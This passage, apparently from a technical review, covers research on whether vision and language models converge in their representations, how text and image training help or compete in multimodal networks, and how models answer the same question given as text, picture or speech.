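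Some of the fall may come from the score itself. When Koepke and colleagues used several captions for each photograph, or several photographs for each caption, the score fell even though they counted any item from the right group as a match. They consider this a limitation of the score, because real images and texts rarely correspond one to one.

They also tested whether short captions were the cause, using ImageNet photographs and AI-written captions of up to 500 words. Alignment improved as captions got longer, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Alignment between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items. It was only 51% to 58% when measured by a method that ranks all the distances between items.

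Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. When they ranked distances only between photographs of the same category, such as one breed of dog, alignment between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the level between vision models. This share should be lower than for all the photographs together if the models differ mainly in the details, but it was higher. The collapse of alignment in large collections is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

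### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that these measures differ in two ways, so the result can't show which difference matters. To get a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that the two networks' trees have in common.

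Across the same 204 combinations of models, this score had a correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score. Both generally rose with model size, even after the correction for chance. Convergence therefore isn't limited to small neighbourhoods, contrary to what Gröger and colleagues had proposed.

You and colleagues then reduced the credit for a shared link or neighbour when the two networks disagreed about its length. Each one counted as

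weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the two distances, after rescaling, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

| Strictness | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

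The scores had to fall because a stricter rule gives less credit for the same mismatch. More importantly, the advantage of larger models also shrank. On both scales, networks converge much more on which items belong together than on the distances between them. The result for distances agrees with Gröger and colleagues. However, You and colleagues used the same 1,024 Wikipedia items, so Koepke and colleagues' objection to small collections also applies to the trees.

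### Better descriptions and newer models

Some of the low alignment in the first experiments came from giving the networks too little information. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared 85 vision models with a range of language models on 1,024 short videos, each with ten captions by different people. The best alignment score rose from about 0.21 with one frame and one caption to nearly 0.4 with many frames and all ten captions, without further training of any model. Different captions mention different parts of a scene, and using ten instead of one raised alignment by 60% on average.

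More information helps only up to a point. The curve Zhu and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, a video model, and at 0.37 for DINOv2, which processes frames one by one. When Koepke and colleagues tested larger collections, with up to 100,000 captioned videos and 100,000 captioned sound recordings, the score for a fixed k fell for both, as it had for photographs. In 143 combinations of video and language models, You et al. also found the same contrast between links and distances.

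Studies conflict most clearly on whether better language models still align better with vision. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study, and compared their alignment with vision to their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The newer models did not continue the old trend. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average would have.

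In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The correlation between alignment and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful, detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when an AI model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The trend does seem to continue in newer models if the captions describe the images well. But Herbst and colleagues also used 1,024 items and k = 10, so their result concerns broad categories and doesn't contradict the collapse in larger collections.

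They also found that the score for two models of the same modality, about 0.5, is a better benchmark than the theoretical maximum of 1. With good captions, vision and language models scored a little over 0.3, so by that benchmark alignment across modalities is substantial but clearly incomplete.

Alignment also varies between images. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found that alignment with language models was up to twice as high for images on which four vision models agreed as for images on which they disagreed. The average alignment over a set of images therefore depends partly on which images are in it. Alignment may also depend on the modality. In *The Platonic Brain* (2026), models of EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) aligned with vision and language models more than expected by chance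 in nearly every comparison, but larger models did not align better.

### What similar representations imply for capabilities

A vision network may not have the same abilities as a language network, even if the similarities between its representations are much the same. Alignment scores compare vectors at one layer, while a capability also depends on how later layers use those vectors. The experiments on BERT showed that a network can contain information it doesn't use.

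CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that its developers trained together so that matching photographs and captions get similar vectors. Herbst and colleagues found that pairs of separately trained vision and language models had higher alignment than CLIP. Yet CLIP can immediately pick the right caption for a photograph, while the separately trained pairs can't, because nothing translates one model's vectors into the other's.

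Networks can also group the same things together but miss a distinction that matters. Zhu and colleagues tested this with artificial videos in which one coloured circle appears before or after another. Each video had three close relatives with the same colours. When the score compared three nearest neighbours (k = 3), many models had almost perfect alignment, because those neighbours were the same three relatives in both the vision and language models. But for a caption such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle", the nearest neighbour in the language models tended to be the caption with the two colours swapped, which describes the opposite order. The score used an average of the vectors for all the words, so a language model may still represent the order elsewhere, but near-perfect alignment was not evidence that it did.

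Correlations with test scores suggest which abilities alignment might reflect. In Herbst and colleagues' experiment, alignment had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on ARC, a set of science questions, but no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. This fits the idea that networks share knowledge about objects more than methods of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues found that video models more aligned with text tended to be better at recognizing actions and estimating depth, but alignment correlated only weakly with the ability to track individual points. These are correlations across models, and better data or training could improve both alignment and test scores without one causing the other.

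#### Leaving out the zebra

A stronger test is whether two networks' representations work together on something new. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They connected a vision network trained only on labelled photographs to a language model through an adapter, a small component that translates image vectors into the language model's vector space. They removed every example of certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the paired images and text. Both networks had already learned these concepts separately. If they arranged concepts in the same way, an adapter that had learned to translate horses and stripes should also translate a zebra.

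A model with 7 billion weights named the concepts missing from its training data in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the data included them. Some knowledge may have carried over, but far too little to assume the combined model has an ability just because both of its parts have the relevant knowledge.

Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between images and text. Two of their photographs, a red bus in a British city and an old building at night, had a similarity of 0.96 in the vision model, while the captions had a similarity of 0.44 in the language model. Analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" also worked much better with text vectors than with image vectors. The researchers expect these differences to remain however large the models become, because a network can't recover information that a caption leaves out. That is a good argument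 against complete convergence, but it doesn't show that the failure with missing concepts will persist, since recognising a pizza may require only part of the information in a photograph.

#### Moving a concept from one network to another

Another test is to change a representation and see whether the network's output changes as expected. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, calculated the direction in a language model's vector space that most increases the model's tendency to produce each word. They did the same for each category in vision networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Using some of the category names, they found a single rotation that roughly turns the language model's directions into a vision network's. They then rotated the language model's direction for a category they had not used and added it to that network's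 activations.

On average, the odds of that category rose about twentyfold relative to the others. The method also worked from vision to language, and it worked both ways for all 437 combinations of models. This is better evidence than an alignment score, because the later layers of one network responded to a direction from the other. But on a logarithmic scale, the effect was only 23% as large as that of the vision network's own direction, and the equivalent figure from vision to language was 20%. About two thirds of the increase went to closely related categories, so much of what carried over was something like "a kind of dog" rather than a particular breed.

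The vision networks were not trained on text, but people had sorted their training photographs into named categories. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from photographs without such labels, did not match the language models in this way and did worse than a comparison with randomised layers. Murphy and Brostow conclude that this kind of alignment seems to require training towards meaningful outputs, such as words or categories. At least some of the agreement between vision and language may therefore come from human labels, as the system view predicts, rather than from both networks learning about the same world independently.

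## What happens when one network learns from several kinds of input together

Most of the networks compared so far learned from a single modality. When a network learns from several, training on images can improve its performance on text, which researchers call synergy, or reduce it, which they call competition. Both effects can occur in the same network, and the balance between them depends heavily on how the network is built.

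Much of the evidence comes from two studies led by researchers at Meta, one by Tong and colleagues from March 2026 and the other, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, from August. In both, a transformer starts from random weights and learns to predict text and remove noise from images. By default, images first pass through SigLIP 2, an encoder that was already trained on captioned images and whose weights stay fixed.

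Both teams measure text prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the average error per token. A perplexity of 16 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between 16 equally likely tokens. For images, they measure how far the network's reconstruction is from the original. Lower is better for both measures.

### Which weights text and images can share

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained five versions of one transformer to find out where competition arises. In one version, text and image tokens went through the same weights. In the others, each modality had its own copy of the feed-forward layers and, in some cases, of the attention layers or the final normalisation. Each version was trained on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens. The table compares four of them with networks trained on text alone or images alone.

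| What text and images share | Change in text perplexity | Change in image error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Attention and final normalisation | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Final normalisation | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| None of these | about 0 | about 0 |

Sharing everything made the network worse at both modalities. With separate feed-forward layers and shared attention, it did better than the single-modality networks. Also separating the final normalisation led to smaller gains. The researchers suggest that shared attention lets each modality benefit from the other, while the feed-forward layers have to do different work for each. However, separating attention also stopped text and image tokens from attending to each other, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit comes from sharing the attention weights or from exchanging information.

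The effects are small. Perplexity was about 16 in the team's longer runs, so the changes in the first two rows are between 1% and 2%. All the runs used the same random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with a different one.

The data were also deliberately simple, to make the differences easier to see. The networks in the perplexity column learned ordinary web text alongside images of a single colour, and those in the other column learned photographs alongside text in which every word was one letter repeated a few times. The harm from full sharing is therefore rather surprising, because a network with 1.5 billion weights needs very few of them to learn plain coloured squares. The harm more likely came from the two modalities pulling the same weights in different directions than from a shortage of weights.

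#### From coloured squares to photographs

The researchers then kept the version with separate feed-forward layers and varied the images. These ranged from single colours, patterns and random noise to pictures of text, photographs of signs, video and ordinary photographs, most of them without captions. Single colours lowered text perplexity by 0.211 and noise by 0.183, while video raised it by 0.052 and photographs by 0.075. When the researchers varied the text instead, every kind of text helped the network reconstruct photographs, but repeated letters helped more than real web text.

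They conclude that synergy and competition are both always present, and that competition grows as the data become more complex. In a control experiment, a network that processed both modalities but received a training signal from only one did about as well as a network trained on that one alone, which supports the idea that the effect comes from learning.

This fits poorly with the convergence view. If modalities help each other because they describe the same world, photographs should help with text more than coloured squares do. The benefit from coloured squares can't come from information about the world, since they contain almost none. It may have more to do with how the weights develop during training, much as the scale of GPT-2's weights was part of why they helped Lu and colleagues' networks.

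#### Two meanings of "dense"

Tong and colleagues report that a "dense" network trained on text and images reached a lower perplexity on web text than a text-only network (13.3 compared with 13.6) and generated better images than a network trained only to generate images. These results seem to conflict with *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, in which a dense network did worse at both.

The two teams probably mean different things by "dense". In the August study, text and images share all the weights of a dense network. Tong and colleagues give each modality its own feed-forward layers by default, and in one comparison they call a network of this kind dense. They don't say whether the dense network in the result above had separate layers, and one of their tables lists a dense network with too few weights to have them, so some doubt remains. But their direct test of separate feed-forward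 layers agrees with the August result. The separate layers lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 with ordinary text and images, so the advantage isn't limited to simple data.

Tong and colleagues also traced some of the competition to captions. Captioned images made text prediction worse, while video without captions did not. The harm was greater when the captions differed more from the web text that made up the rest of the training data, and AI-written captions differed most. The network was worse at text partly because it had learned from a different sort of text, as the system view would predict. But captions can't be the only cause, because photographs slightly raised perplexity in the August experiment even though most had no captions.

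### What passes from one task to another

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* fixed the training for one task at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another to see what a network can carry over from one task to another. The tasks were predicting text, describing images and generating images.

| Added training | Effect on text | Effect on questions about images | Effect on generating images |
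|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | Better | Better |
| Describing images | Slightly worse | – | Better |
| Generating images | Little change | Little change | – |

Training on text helped with every kind of task, but training on image generation didn't help with any. Text helped even when it replaced image data. With the total fixed at one trillion tokens, raising the share of text from 10% to 70% and cutting the share of image descriptions from 45% to 15% increased the average score on questions about images from 32.7 to 38.1. The score fell to 35.8 when text made up 90%.

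Some of this advantage comes from the tests. Questions about images require answers in words, and a network that generates an image from a prompt has to understand the prompt. Tong and colleagues, who also found that text helps with images more than images help with text, give prompt understanding as the likely reason for better image generation. But it can't explain why extra text also lowered the error for images generated without any prompt. The August team regards that result as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. However, repeated letters lowered the same error more than web text did, so a lower error is not good evidence of shared knowledge.

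An experiment by Tong and colleagues provides stronger evidence for transfer. They trained one network on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or video without captions. The networks trained on mixed data all did better. Results were similar for a robot navigation task, in which a network must predict the next view from several camera frames and a movement command. Replacing half of the navigation data with ordinary video worked better than using navigation data alone. Replacing it with text also helped, though this may be partly because the commands were also text. In both experiments, diversity may also matter more than modality, since a network gains less and less from more of the same material.

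#### Removing the colour yellow

Ordinary data make it hard to tell what a network learned from which task. The August team therefore generated about a million scenes of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres, and used them to train a network to draw scenes and answer questions about them. They removed one concept, such as yellow, from the training data for one of the two tasks. If the network draws yellow objects correctly after training on them only in descriptions and questions, it must have transferred the concept from one task to the other.

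Learning about a colour or shape in one task did not help the network with the other task. A network that had only answered questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than one that had never encountered yellow in either task, and the same was true in reverse. For size, number and position, answering questions helped with drawing, but drawing did not help with answering questions, apart from a small effect for number.

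The researchers then trained the networks for another 2,000 steps with the missing colour or shape included. Networks that had previously drawn it learned to answer questions about it much faster than those that had never encountered it. Their average accuracy over this period was 0.13 to 0.27 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1. Earlier practice at answering questions made no difference when networks learned to draw a colour, and only a slight difference when they learned to draw a shape.

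Drawing yellow objects had evidently left something useful in the network, but the network couldn't use it to answer questions until it had some practice. Gideoni and colleagues' combined model had a similar problem with concepts missing from its paired data, but here one set of weights had learned both tasks from the start. Sharing weights therefore doesn't guarantee that an ability learned in one form will be available in another. The details are less certain, because the researchers used only 100 prompts for each concept and had another AI model judge the drawings. SigLIP 2 had also surely seen yellow objects in its own training, so the concept was missing only from the main network's training.

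### Adding images late

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested the common practice of adding images to a language model late in training. Each network was trained on one trillion tokens, of which the first 0 to 800 billion were text alone. The later the images were added, the worse the networks did on nearly all the image tests. But the networks that started on images later also saw fewer of them, because only the tokens left after the text-only phase were split equally between text and images. The network that began with 800 billion tokens of text saw 100 billion tokens of image data, compared with 500 billion for the one trained on both throughout.

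A larger experiment suggests that starting with images early helps, but much less than the first experiment indicated. Two networks learned from two trillion tokens with the same total amount of image data, but one received no images until 60% of the way through training. That network scored 40.7 on questions about images, compared with 41.4 for the network that had images from the beginning. It was also slightly worse at text (51.8 against 52.9) and about equal on a test of whether generated images match their prompts.

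The researchers also looked inside five networks that had learned from different amounts of text, after giving each the same further training on text and images. The more text a network had learned from before this training, the weaker the activations in its image feed-forward layers and the lower its attention to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model can often predict the answer from the words, so it learns less from the image. That would fit the evidence that models sometimes answer questions about a picture without using it. However, weaker activations can still carry the necessary information, and the researchers did not run ablations to check whether these do.

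Researchers also tried teaching networks text, image description and image generation one after another, in all six possible orders. On the image tests, none of these networks matched one that learned all three together, even when 12.5% of the training data repeated earlier tasks. This included the networks that started with images, as children do.

### Why images need more data as networks grow

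Developers with a fixed amount of computation can train a large network on few tokens or a small one on many. For a network with N weights and D training tokens, the computation C is roughly 6ND. Tong and colleagues trained networks of different sizes at several levels of computation and found the size with the lowest error at each level. They then fitted two formulas:

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

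The exponent b was 0.53 for text and 0.63 for images. For text, data and network size should therefore grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the computation, the best amount of data is about 3.4 times larger for text and about 4.3 times larger for images.

This difference adds up as networks grow. Combining the two formulas gives D ∝ N^(b/a), so the ratio of image data to text data should grow as

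N^(0.63/0.37 − 0.53/0.47) ≈ N^0.57

A network with 100 billion weights would need 14 times as much image data per token of text as one with a billion, and a network with a trillion would need 51 times as much. A developer who keeps the same proportions for a larger network will train it too little on images or too much on text. The larger network could then be weaker at images than at text simply because its developers used a mixture that had worked well for a smaller one.

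The prediction for a trillion weights is a long extrapolation, since the experiments only went up to about 10²¹ operations. The exponents may also depend on the encoder and the image objective, as the exponent for speech depended on the units in Higuchi and colleagues' experiments. The measured exponents describe one way of learning from images, and another could need less data.

### Networks that choose which weights to use

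Separate feed-forward layers divide a network equally between text and images, although the two may not need equal shares. A mixture of experts leaves the division to the network. It replaces each feed-forward layer with many alternatives, called experts, and adds a small component called a router. For each token, the router multiplies the token's vector h by a learned matrix W and converts the results into a probability for each expert:

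p = softmax(Wh)

Only the K experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The layer then averages their outputs, weighted by those probabilities rescaled to add up to one. In one of Tong and colleagues' networks, each layer has 256 experts and uses 16 per token, so each token passes through only 1.5 billion of the network's 13.5 billion weights.

Tong and colleagues repeated their scaling experiments with networks of this kind. The data exponent rose to 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, which narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same calculation, a network that uses 100 times as many weights per token would need about 5 times as much image data for each token of text, instead of 14 times as much. Most of the change comes from text. Tong and colleagues explain that text benefits from many weights, which a mixture of experts can supply without more computation per token.

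Using a mixture of experts does not completely remove competition between text and images. With the same computation, a mixture of experts trained on both had a perplexity of 12.3, and one trained only on text had 12.0. A dense network trained on both had 13.3, so adding images worsened perplexity much less than using experts improved it.

#### Experts for text and experts for images

A router only receives a token's vector. No one tells it which modality the token came from, but experts specialise by modality anyway. To measure this, Tong and colleagues recorded how often each expert processed text tokens and image tokens, and calculated

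S = (R_text − R_image) / (R_text + R_image)

where R_text and R_image are the shares of text and image tokens that reach the expert. An expert that processes 12% of text tokens and 3% of image tokens has S = 9/15 = 0.6. They counted an expert as specialised in text if S was above 0.5, which means it was more than three times as likely to process a text token as an image token, and as specialised in images if S was below −0.5.

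Most experts specialised in text, especially in the early layers, while later layers had more image experts and more that processed both. This happened even though part of the training objective encouraged the network to use all its experts equally. The network used largely the same experts to describe images as to generate them, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. The specialisation was partly built in, because the network had an expert reserved for each modality, but the router was free to choose among the others.

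In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in published models. They gave each model 3,840 text tokens and 3,840 image patches, and calculated what share of each expert's tokens was text. An expert with no preference would have a share of about 50%. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the shares formed two groups, with peaks at 0% to 5% (462 experts) and 60% to 65% (433 experts), so the preference for images was much more extreme than the preference for text. The shares in Gemma 4 26B-A4B also formed two groups. In Kimi-VL-A3B, most experts had no strong preference, perhaps because it has 64 experts per layer and the other two models have 128.

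However, the text and images in this experiment also differed in content. The text included legal questions, medical exams and arithmetic problems, while the images included flowers and tissue samples. Marsili and colleagues also found that experts specialise by subject, with separate groups for medicine, mathematics and aerial photography. The network tended to use the same experts for classes of objects with related meanings, such as jellyfish and sea slugs, even when they looked quite different. Some of the apparent specialisation by modality could therefore be specialisation by subject. The 462 experts that processed almost no text are hard to explain this way, since both sets of data included medicine and mathematics.

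Specialisation fits the input view, because different inputs lead the network to use different weights. But a router can easily separate text from images if their vectors lie in different regions, and two experts could then learn to do much the same thing. Separate tests on matched content are needed to show whether a model uses different parts for the same task in each modality.

Designers can also impose specialisation, but seem to gain little from it. *MoIIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added images to existing language models and compared several designs with four experts per layer. With the smaller language model, the average score on 13 tests was 57.1 without experts, 57.2 when the router could choose any expert and 57.4 when text and images had separate experts. The best design, with one expert for text, one for images and two shared, scored 57.9. With a larger language model,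 the four scores ranged from 59.4 to 60.6 in nearly the same order. Combining shared and separate experts worked best in both cases, which agrees with the experiments on attention and feed-forward layers.

### One encoder for images, sound and text

The Meta studies did not include sound. Lau and colleagues trained one network, Omni-C, on images, sound and text. It also differs from the Meta models in having no mixture of experts and no separate feed-forward layers. The researchers used about 1.28 million examples of each modality so that none would dominate, and compared Omni-C with specialist networks of the same design.

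They tested the networks in three ways: without further training, with a linear classifier trained on the network's output, and after adjusting about 12% of the weights for each task. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the specialist first and Omni-C second.

| Further training | Images (9 tasks) | Sound (4 tasks) | Text (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 35.7 | 13.0 / 9.9 | 42.7 / 34.7 |
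| Linear classifier | 64.7 / 63.6 | 33.1 / 34.9 | 60.9 / 61.3 |
| 12% of the weights | 84.1 / 82.1 | 61.1 / 58.1 | 84.3 / 81.7 |

Without further training, Omni-C was much worse than the specialists at text and somewhat worse at sound. About three quarters of the difference in text came from one task, sorting news articles by topic, where the specialist scored 80.8% and Omni-C 56.1%. With a linear classifier, Omni-C was slightly ahead on both sound and text, so its vectors did contain the relevant information, but extracting it required a trained classifier. When the researchers also adjusted some of the weights, the specialists were ahead again by two to three points.

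The type of test can change which modalities appear to compete. Lau and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of modalities. When tested without further training, a network that had learned sound with text scored 11.8% on sound, and one that had learned sound with images scored 9.2%. With a linear classifier, the sound-and-text network scored 34.5% and the sound-and-image network scored 36.2%. Images therefore seem to interfere with learning sound in the first test but help with it in the second.

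Omni-C's results make it unlikely that different objectives are the only cause of competition. In the Meta studies, text and images had different objectives, which could by itself cause competition for the shared weights. Omni-C used the same kind of objective for every modality and had no pretrained encoder, but it still scored a few points below the specialists after fine-tuning. However, it had to learn from three times as many examples with the same number of weights, and a larger network might have narrowed the gap.

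### Training without a caption-trained encoder

The image encoder, SigLIP 2, makes the results of both Meta studies harder to interpret. It learned from captions to group images by how people describe them, so its vectors already reflect human language before they reach the main network. When text helps the network with images, some of the benefit may come from connections between the two that the encoder had already learned.

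Both teams therefore also trained networks on raw pixels. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the pattern of transfer stayed the same. Text helped the network answer questions about images and generate them, learning to describe images helped it generate them, and learning to generate images had little effect on anything else. Single-colour images still helped with text, lowering perplexity by 0.266 with raw pixels and 0.211 with SigLIP 2. They lowered it by only 0.024 when the network used SigLIP 2 to interpret images and a different encoder to generate them. So synergy doesn't require an encoder trained with captions, but the size of the synergy can vary about tenfold depending on how images enter the network.

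Tong and colleagues compared raw pixels with several encoders and found that raw pixels gave the best text perplexity, although the differences were small. Networks that used raw pixels were only a little worse at answering questions about images, but clearly worse at generating them. A network that had learned from text and images together answered questions about images better than one that had first learned from text alone, even when the encoder had learned from images without captions, as DINOv2 had.

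The raw-pixel networks still had captions in their own training data. Both teams also trained their networks on written questions and answers before testing them on images. These experiments rule out the encoder as the only link between images and language, but they don't show what a network would learn from text and images that nobody had paired.

The difference in objectives also remains with raw pixels. An error in predicting a word and an error in reconstructing an image have no common unit, so the experimenter has to decide how much each one counts. When Tong and colleagues replaced their fixed ratio of three to one with one that adjusted itself during training, the score for image generation with SigLIP 2 rose from 0.570 to 0.612, but text perplexity worsened from 15.06 to 15.36. Changing only the balance between the two errors harmed text about as much as sharing every weight did in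 the August experiment.

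## Asking the same question as text, image or sound

The training experiments compare networks that learned from different data or by different methods. A matched-question test uses one trained model, keeps its weights fixed and changes only the form of the question. For example, the model may receive the same question as text, as a picture of the text and as a recording of someone reading it aloud.

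### Equal accuracy on different questions

Researchers usually compare formats by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. But a model can have the same accuracy in two formats and succeed on different questions in each. In this invented example, it adds five pairs of numbers as text and as pictures:

| Sum | Correct answer | Answer to text | Answer to picture |
|---|---|---|---|
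| 56 + 14 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 38 + 27 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 49 + 16 | 65 | 65 | 55 |
| 67 + 25 | 92 | 82 | 92 |
| 78 + 46 | 124 | 114 | 134 |

Accuracy is 60% in both formats, so the scores show no performance gap. Yet the model gives the same answer in both formats for only two of the five sums. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, used three measures that reveal this:

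consistency = questions with the same answer in every format / all questions

failure rate = questions solved in some formats but not all / questions solved in at least one

coverage = questions solved in at least one format / all questions

In the example, consistency is 40%, the failure rate is 50% and coverage is 80%. The researchers found almost the same pattern in a real model, Mistral-Small, when it solved algebra puzzles as text, as pictures and in a mixed format. Its accuracy was 60.7% on text and 62.0% on both pictures and the mixed format, but its consistency was only 41.3%. Of the puzzles it solved in at least one format, it failed 52% in at least one other.

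Some of this inconsistency may have nothing to do with modality, since a model that is unsure of an answer may also change it when someone rewords a written question. If chance alone decided each answer, a model with 60% accuracy in three formats would have a failure rate of 77%. Mistral-Small's successes therefore overlapped across formats more than chance would predict, but far from completely. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't measure ability.

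### Pictures of text that the model can read

Van Sprang and colleagues tested 15 models on questions about general knowledge, science and arithmetic, and on 150 new algebra puzzles that no model could have seen in training. To rule out misreading, they asked each model to transcribe every picture. Their main results include only the questions for which a model transcribed every letter and digit correctly.

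Consistency ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Adding the questions with transcription errors lowered consistency by at most 1.6 points, so misreading explains very little of the inconsistency. But the researchers chose short questions and large, clear type to make reading easy, so misreading would matter more in images that are harder to read.

Most models did better with text, but on some tasks models sometimes did better with pictures. Phi-4 solved 76.5% of arithmetic word problems when they were given as text and 54.5% when they were given as pictures, but it solved more of the algebra puzzles as pictures (17.3%) than as text (13.3%). InternVL3-2B also did better on the puzzles as pictures, solving 33.3% compared with 14.0% as text. These results would be hard to explain if pictures of text were simply a worse source of information.

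A model's accuracy can also differ more between two kinds of picture than between a picture and text. In a separate test, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions. GPT-5-mini was right 96.4% of the time when the position was given as text, 94.0% as a drawn diagram and 61.5% as a photograph of a real board. The pieces are harder to locate in a photograph, and this difficulty, rather than images in general, seems to cause the lower accuracy.

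Larger models from the same family were not clearly more consistent. InternVL3's consistency rose from 78.4% at 14 billion weights to 80.8% at 78 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 84.7% at 32 billion to 83.7% at 72 billion. This is some evidence against the convergence view, although models in one family share most of their training methods, so something other than size may limit their consistency. Across families, models whose internal vectors for images and their matching words were more similar tended to be more consistent, as the convergence view predicts. This is only a correlation, and models that are better overall may have both properties.

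All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran the closed ones with extended reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Multiplying numbers in five forms

Multiplication makes it possible to separate reading from calculation, because an experimenter can make the calculation harder while the reading stays easy. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same 10,000 problems as text, as pictures and, where a model accepted it, as speech. In further versions, they wrote the numbers out as words. They measured the difficulty of a problem by its arithmetic load:

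C = total number of digits × number of non-zero digits

For 47 × 36, C is 4 × 4 = 16. For two four-digit numbers without zeros, it is 64. The researchers then fitted a curve for each model and format:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁C))

The curve gives a 50% chance of a correct answer at C = −β₀/β₁. The table shows this value for four models, and a higher value means the model can handle harder problems.

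| Model | Digits | Number words | Picture of digits | Picture of number words | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 54 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 74 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 61 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 65 | 62 | 51 | – |

The format made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-VL-235B, but a large difference to Grok 4.20. All four models received the same problems, so the input alone can't explain why only some of them have a gap between formats. Difficulty mattered much more than format, and most models' accuracy was close to zero above a load of 100. When Balter and colleagues asked models only to read the numbers, accuracy was above 99% in every modality, so most of the errors arose in the calculation.

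Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in any modality up to a load of 100. It also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models and took over an hour per modality, while they took minutes. When the researchers extended the range, it began to fail at a load of about 360, which is equivalent to multiplying two ten-digit numbers that each contain one zero. The gap may have disappeared because the model was better at arithmetic or because it worked through each problem at length, but this experiment doesn't show which.

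#### Which calculation method the model uses

A model might also use a different method for pictures than for text. Balter and colleagues considered three:

- Column multiplication works digit by digit and carries, as children learn at school.
- Decomposition splits one number, so 47 × 36 becomes 40 × 36 + 7 × 36.
- Rounding starts from a convenient number and corrects the result, so 49 × 51 becomes 50² − 1.

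The researchers showed two Qwen models a problem followed by a short opening line that described one of the methods. They then calculated how improbable that line was under each model, as the average −log p per token. A low value suggests that the model is likely to continue with that method. As a baseline, they used a neutral line about solving the problem step by step.

Decomposition had the lowest value of the three methods for both models and in both formats, so there is no sign that pictures make the models switch methods. This evidence is weak because the three methods were less than 0.07 apart for the smaller model with text, and every method was less probable than the neutral line in the other three cases. The test also measures what a model is likely to write, which may not match its internal calculation.

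Another version of the test did find a difference between the formats. It compared the probabilities the models gave to a correct step in a calculation and to a plausible wrong one. Both models almost always gave the correct step the higher probability, but for the larger model the average difference was 0.88 when the problem was text and only 0.28 when it was a picture.

The researchers trained small add-ons that made a model follow one method, and these made both models less accurate. Of the 432 answers checked per model, 113 of the smaller model's went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. For the larger model, the counts were 117 and four. An add-on that taught only the style of a worked solution also spoiled more answers than it corrected, so the cause may be the extra training rather than any particular method.

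### Pictures lead to shorter answers

A model can fail to solve a sum in a picture even when it can read the sum and knows how to calculate. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They tested seven models on seven sets of questions and found that many write much less when the question is a picture. On the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B worked through the problems given as text, averaging 617 characters per answer, but gave little more than a number for those given as pictures, averaging 32.

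The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K. In the last column, the model first transcribed the picture and then received its own transcript as a new text question.

| Model | Text | Picture | Picture, then transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
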